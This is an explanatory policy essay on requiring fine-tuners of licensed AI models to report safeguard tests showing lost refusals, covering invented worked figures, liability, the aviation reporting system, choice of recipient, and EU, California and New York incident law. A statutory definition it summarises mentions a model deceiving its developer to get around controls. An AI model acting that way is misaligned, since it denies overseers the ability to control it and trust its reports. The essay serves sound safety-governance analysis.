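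Nobody knows much about the resulting harm either. Williams and colleagues call verified examples "surprisingly scarce". Examples may be scarce because it is hard to prove that a modification caused an injury, and because news stories about misuse seldom mention whether anyone had altered the model. Such harm may also be rare. Reports from fine-tuners wouldn't settle the question, since a low test score doesn't show that anyone was injured. But after an incident, an investigator could use them to check whether the model involved had failed a safeguard test.

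### What a licensor could do with a report

Suppose three unconnected medical firms each report that their fine-tuned models now answer questions about overdoses. Before releasing its next model, the licensor could fine-tune a trial copy on blunt medical dialogues, measure how many refusals remain, and adjust the safety training until most of them do. This could take months and would help only the firms that switch to the new version.

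Warning other users is quicker. The licensor could write to every medical licensee within days, but not to people who downloaded the model without leaving an address.

The reports could also change how the licensor releases its next model. If ordinary fine-tuning keeps removing refusals about pathogens, the licensor might offer a more capable model only through hosted fine-tuning. This could prevent more harm than the other responses, because a developer can't recall weights it has published. But the licensor would lose customers, so a few worrying reports might not persuade it.

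A licensor could learn some of this without reports by fine-tuning its own model on many datasets and testing the results, as Domingues and colleagues did with 13 datasets. Reports would add the data that firms actually use, which is more varied than anything a laboratory is likely to assemble. They would be most useful for finding unexpected problems and least useful for confirming known ones, such as the harmful behavior that results from fine-tuning on harmful examples.

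### Why a licensor might prefer not to ask

A licensor that receives a report may become easier to sue. If a patient is injured after the medical firm has sent the licensor its failing scores, the patient's lawyer can show that the licensor knew about the fault. Without the report, the lawyer would have to prove that the licensor should have known, which is harder.

A licensor that learns of a safety problem may also have to tell regulators. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is for developers of the most capable models, requires signatories to update their risk report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the report. They must then give the update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Several reports that fine-tuned versions of a model have lost refusals could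 provide such grounds.

A licensor that collects no reports could still be liable, because courts generally judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have known. If most developers collected reports, one that refused to would look careless. The licensor could also have the fine-tuner agree to cover any damages, though a small firm may be unable to pay. A licensor would be in the worst position if it collected reports and left them unread, so it should hire people to deal with them before it adopts the reporting clause.

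### Accidental and deliberate weakening

Suppose fine-tuners have made 1,000 derivative models that the licensor can't see. They have weakened the safeguards in 50 by accident and in 10 on purpose. They report 80% of the accidental cases and 5% of the deliberate ones. (All these figures are invented.) The expected number of reports is:

50 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.05 = 40.5

The licensor hears about roughly two thirds of the 60 weakened models, and nearly all of those reports concern accidents. Of the 19.5 models it doesn't hear about, 9.5 were weakened deliberately. Deliberate cases therefore make up almost half of the unreported models, compared with a sixth of the original 60.

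The value of the reports therefore depends on how much harm each kind of model does. If every weakened model is equally harmful, the reports cover 67.5% of the harm. If a deliberately weakened model does 20 times as much harm as an accidentally weakened one, they cover only 20%:

(40 + 0.5 × 20) ÷ (50 + 10 × 20) = 50 ÷ 250

At 100 times, they cover less than 9%. It isn't obvious which ratio is realistic. Someone who removes safeguards on purpose is more likely to want dangerous answers, but a clinic's assistant may talk to far more people, including some in distress. Anyone who wants an unrestricted model can also download one whose safeguards others have already removed, so learning about one more such model might prevent little harm.

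An 80% reporting rate for accidents is optimistic, because the licensor gets a report only if the firm runs the test, the test detects the damage, and the firm sends in the result. Suppose nine in ten firms run the test, it misses a quarter of weakened models, as in the earlier example of a six-point loss, and nine in ten firms that see a failure report it. The rate is then 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 61%, and the licensor receives 30 reports of accidents instead of 40.

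The licensor may also receive false alarms. The other 940 models are sound, but about one in 20 would fail a 50-request test by chance. If firms reported 80% of these 47 false failures, the licensor would have about 38 to investigate, more than the 30 genuine reports. A 500-request test would produce almost no false failures.

Harsher penalties wouldn't raise the 5% reporting rate much, because people who hide a change don't expect anyone to find it. The few who do report a deliberate change will probably have a respectable reason for it, such as security work. The duty would still help a little against those who don't report, because a licensor that discovered an unreported model could end the licence over the missing report without proving what the fine-tuner meant to do with the model.

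### Testing costs and safety research

If the test costs $500 per model in computing and staff time (another invented figure), testing all 1,000 models costs $500,000, or $12,500 for each of the 40 accidentally weakened models that firms report. This excludes the licensor's cost of reading the reports. The price seems cheap if a report prevents a poisoning and expensive if the firm's customers would never have asked a dangerous question.

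Much of the benefit comes from the test rather than the report. A firm that sees a bad score may repair its model without telling anyone. If 30 of the 40 firms would do so, the report adds help for the other 10 and lessons for everyone else. A licensor worried about discouraging customers could require the test, make the report voluntary, and still keep much of the safety benefit. But it would not see the pattern of problems across firms, which it needs to correct the next model.

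Safety researchers, who often weaken models on purpose, could object that the specimen clause would make them send their results to the company whose product they were criticising, often before publication. Some would choose a model without the clause, and the licensor would then learn less about its own model than if it had not required reports.

An exemption for models that nobody outside the research team uses would solve most of this. Few useful reports would be lost, because people with bad intentions who claimed to be researchers would seldom have reported anyway. The licensor could also promise not to end a researcher's licence over a published finding.

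### The danger of collecting weakened models

A duty to return modified models would gather the weakened ones in one place, with the licensor holding about 40 in the example above. An employee could misuse one, and a thief could take them all in a single break-in. The files could also leak in transit. If each transfer has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 40 transfers is about 4%.

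The added risk from theft of returned models depends on the original model. If its weights are public, a thief gains little from a version without safeguards, since removing them from a public copy is cheap. If the weights are secret, the licensor already stores the original, and anyone who stole it could do the fine-tuning themselves. Most of the extra danger comes from what fine-tuners have added. A vaccine company's model may contain far more information about pathogens than the original did, and its training data could be more useful to an attacker than its weights. Such models are also the ones a licensor would have the strongest safety reason to examine.

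Returned files can endanger the licensor too. Files in some weight formats can run hidden code when opened. A licensor that trained its next model on returned data could also reproduce in that model the fault it was trying to study.

The licensor can usually avoid holding a copy of the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuner could give it temporary access to send test requests and see only the answers. The licensor could then check the reported score, but couldn't study how training had changed the weights. If it needs the weights, it could examine them on a machine with no internet connection and delete them afterwards.

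### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has long had a system that encourages people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. *NASA ASRS reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), traces the reporting system to the investigation of the December crash, which found that people in aviation were not sharing information.

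The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's licence, started the programme in April 1975. It soon decided that pilots would report more freely to another organisation, and that August it agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports. The FAA pays for the system, but under its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it does not ask NASA for information that would identify anyone involved in a reported incident.

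A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, fills in a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached. Otherwise, analysts may contact the pilot with questions before NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. NASA removes other identifying details, sends urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes what it learns. According to NASA, the professional staff are active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics, so they understand the work described in the reports.

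The receipt is valuable because the FAA may learn of the mistake some other way, such as from radar. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

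AOPA says pilots often file reports to qualify for this waiver, so the system doesn't depend on public spirit alone. As of 2021, the FAA said confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management. Flying has become safer for many reasons, so this record doesn't prove that the reports prevent crashes.

A similar arrangement could work for the medical firm. It would send its scores to a neutral body within 10 days of the test and get a receipt. If the licensor later discovered the fault, it could require a repair but not end the licence. Someone who had removed safeguards on purpose would get no protection, as is the case for a pilot who deliberately breaks a rule. The licensor could write this waiver into its contract without a new law.

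Other parts of the aviation reporting system are harder to copy. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but a licensor can't waive a patient's right to sue or stop a regulator from investigating. Removing names also protects firms less when there are only a few. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reporting for AI agents, suggests replacing free text with broad categories, each covering enough reports to hide the individual ones. Analysts would then lose some of the detail that explains a fault. Fine-tuners also have to run a test to find a safety-relevant change, whereas a pilot usually notices flying at the wrong altitude.

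The American system is voluntary, but a mandatory one can offer similar protection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove names from reports, and avoid punishing the people who file them. It also warns that fear of exposing intellectual property leads companies to report less.

### Choosing a recipient

The reports could go to the licensor, a regulator, a neutral body, or a government AI institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them.

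| Recipient | Can it correct the original model? | Can it punish the fine-tuner? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensor | Yes | Under the licence | It may be a rival, or prefer not to know |
| Regulator | No, but it may be able to order changes | Yes, if the law covers the fine-tuner | Firms fear penalties, and staff may be few |
| Government AI institute | No, but it can advise | Usually not | Its priorities can change with the government |
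| Neutral body | No | No | It needs funding and the licensor's cooperation |

A licensor that receives the reports itself would investigate and judge fine-tuners, some of them its competitors, for faults that might be partly its own. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to argue for separating operators, regulators and investigators, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. It also cites Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators.

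A regulator could require reports even from firms that no licensor wants to pursue, but it might not be able to handle many. New York's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An AI institute is more likely than a regulator to have people who can interpret a safeguard test and are cleared to see classified information about weapons. Companies would want a firm promise that the institute wouldn't pass their names to prosecutors, except in cases like those NASA refers.

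Some neutral channels already exist. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists several, including 0DIN, a service run by the software organisation Mozilla that passes reports of AI flaws to the companies affected. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, mostly from the news. It held 657 incidents in May 2024, and a similar database, AIAAIC, held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Anyone could submit reports to either database, but neither offered an incentive. A weakened safeguard that has never made the news is unlikely to appear in them.

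Under a negotiated licence, it makes sense for the fine-tuner to report directly to the licensor if the two don't compete. If they do, the fine-tuner could report to a neutral body, which would pass on the scores and a general description of the training data but withhold the fine-tuner's name and plans. The licensor could still correct its next model and warn its customers, though it would have to advise the fine-tuner through the neutral body. Either recipient could send copies of the most serious reports, such as those about biological weapons, to a government institute.

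### Proposals to regulate fine-tuners

A government could impose duties on fine-tuners directly instead of leaving licensors to set them in licences. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three approaches.

Under direct regulation, fine-tuners might have to register, test their models, or report to the regulator, the original developer or both. The regulator could then intervene against a dangerous model without waiting for the licensor. Careful firms would know their legal duties, and even a light duty such as registration would show the regulator who was modifying models. But fine-tuners are numerous and varied, and the costs would burden small firms most. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules. A fine-tuner might also lack the information or access needed to find or fix a fault.

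The government could instead make original developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification, for example by vetting customers or monitoring fine-tuning. It would then have far fewer companies to supervise. But the regulator couldn't act directly against a fine-tuner, and an overly cautious developer might ban useful changes or watch its customers too closely. Many of these measures would also be impractical for open-weight models.

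Relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability for negligence, with no new regulation, would burden firms least. But firms may ignore the guidance, and an injured person may find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a model.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, and requiring original developers to address modification whenever governments regulate their models. They would regulate fine-tuners directly only if evidence of harm justified it. The rule they sketch would cover a fine-tuner if the original model was already regulated and the fine-tuner either had intentionally or knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe the change created an unacceptable risk. The fine-tuner would have to register, describe the modification and its purpose, and show that the risk was acceptable.

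This targets dangerous changes better than the EU's computing-power threshold does, but the word "knowingly" gives firms a reason not to test. The medical firm would be covered once it had seen its scores, but perhaps not before. A licence that required the test would close that gap. A government could also require every licensor of a highly capable model to include a reporting clause, so that fine-tuners couldn't escape the duty by switching to another developer's model. That would still do little about models already published without such a clause.

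### What current law requires

Existing laws mostly require developers to report serious incidents after they happen. They do not require fine-tuners to report weakened safeguards.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice sets deadlines for its signatories, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

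The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also requires signatories to make it easier for fine-tuners to report serious incidents, either to the signatory or to the authorities, by telling them about any direct reporting channels. So the licensor may have to tell the medical firm where to report, but the code doesn't oblige the firm to report anything. Article 73 of the Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that this duty falls on the system's provider and is meant partly to give authorities early warning. The medical firm could be such a provider if its assistant counted as high-risk, but the duty would cover incidents rather than test scores.

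California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including their own later fine-tuning. That threshold is roughly 77 million times the 1.3 × 10¹⁸ or so operations used by the firm in the earlier example. The law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

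A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and somebody is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

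"Catastrophic" here means a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. A ten-point drop in refusals does not meet that definition. If a fine-tuner broke its licence by removing safeguards and somebody died as a result, the licensor might have to report an unauthorised modification, but only after the death. California also accepts reports from the public through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

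New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions. The deadline is much shorter. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public may also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028, the oversight office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents. On 17 November, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

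Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for the most powerful models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

New York State Senate's *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the state's office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office might eventually use this power to make frontier developers disclose what they learn about weakened derivative models. Requiring fine-tuners to report would probably take a new law, because the current one places its reporting duties on frontier developers. A rule that covered only what developers already know would also give them another reason not to ask fine-tuners about changes, unless the office required developers to collect those reports.
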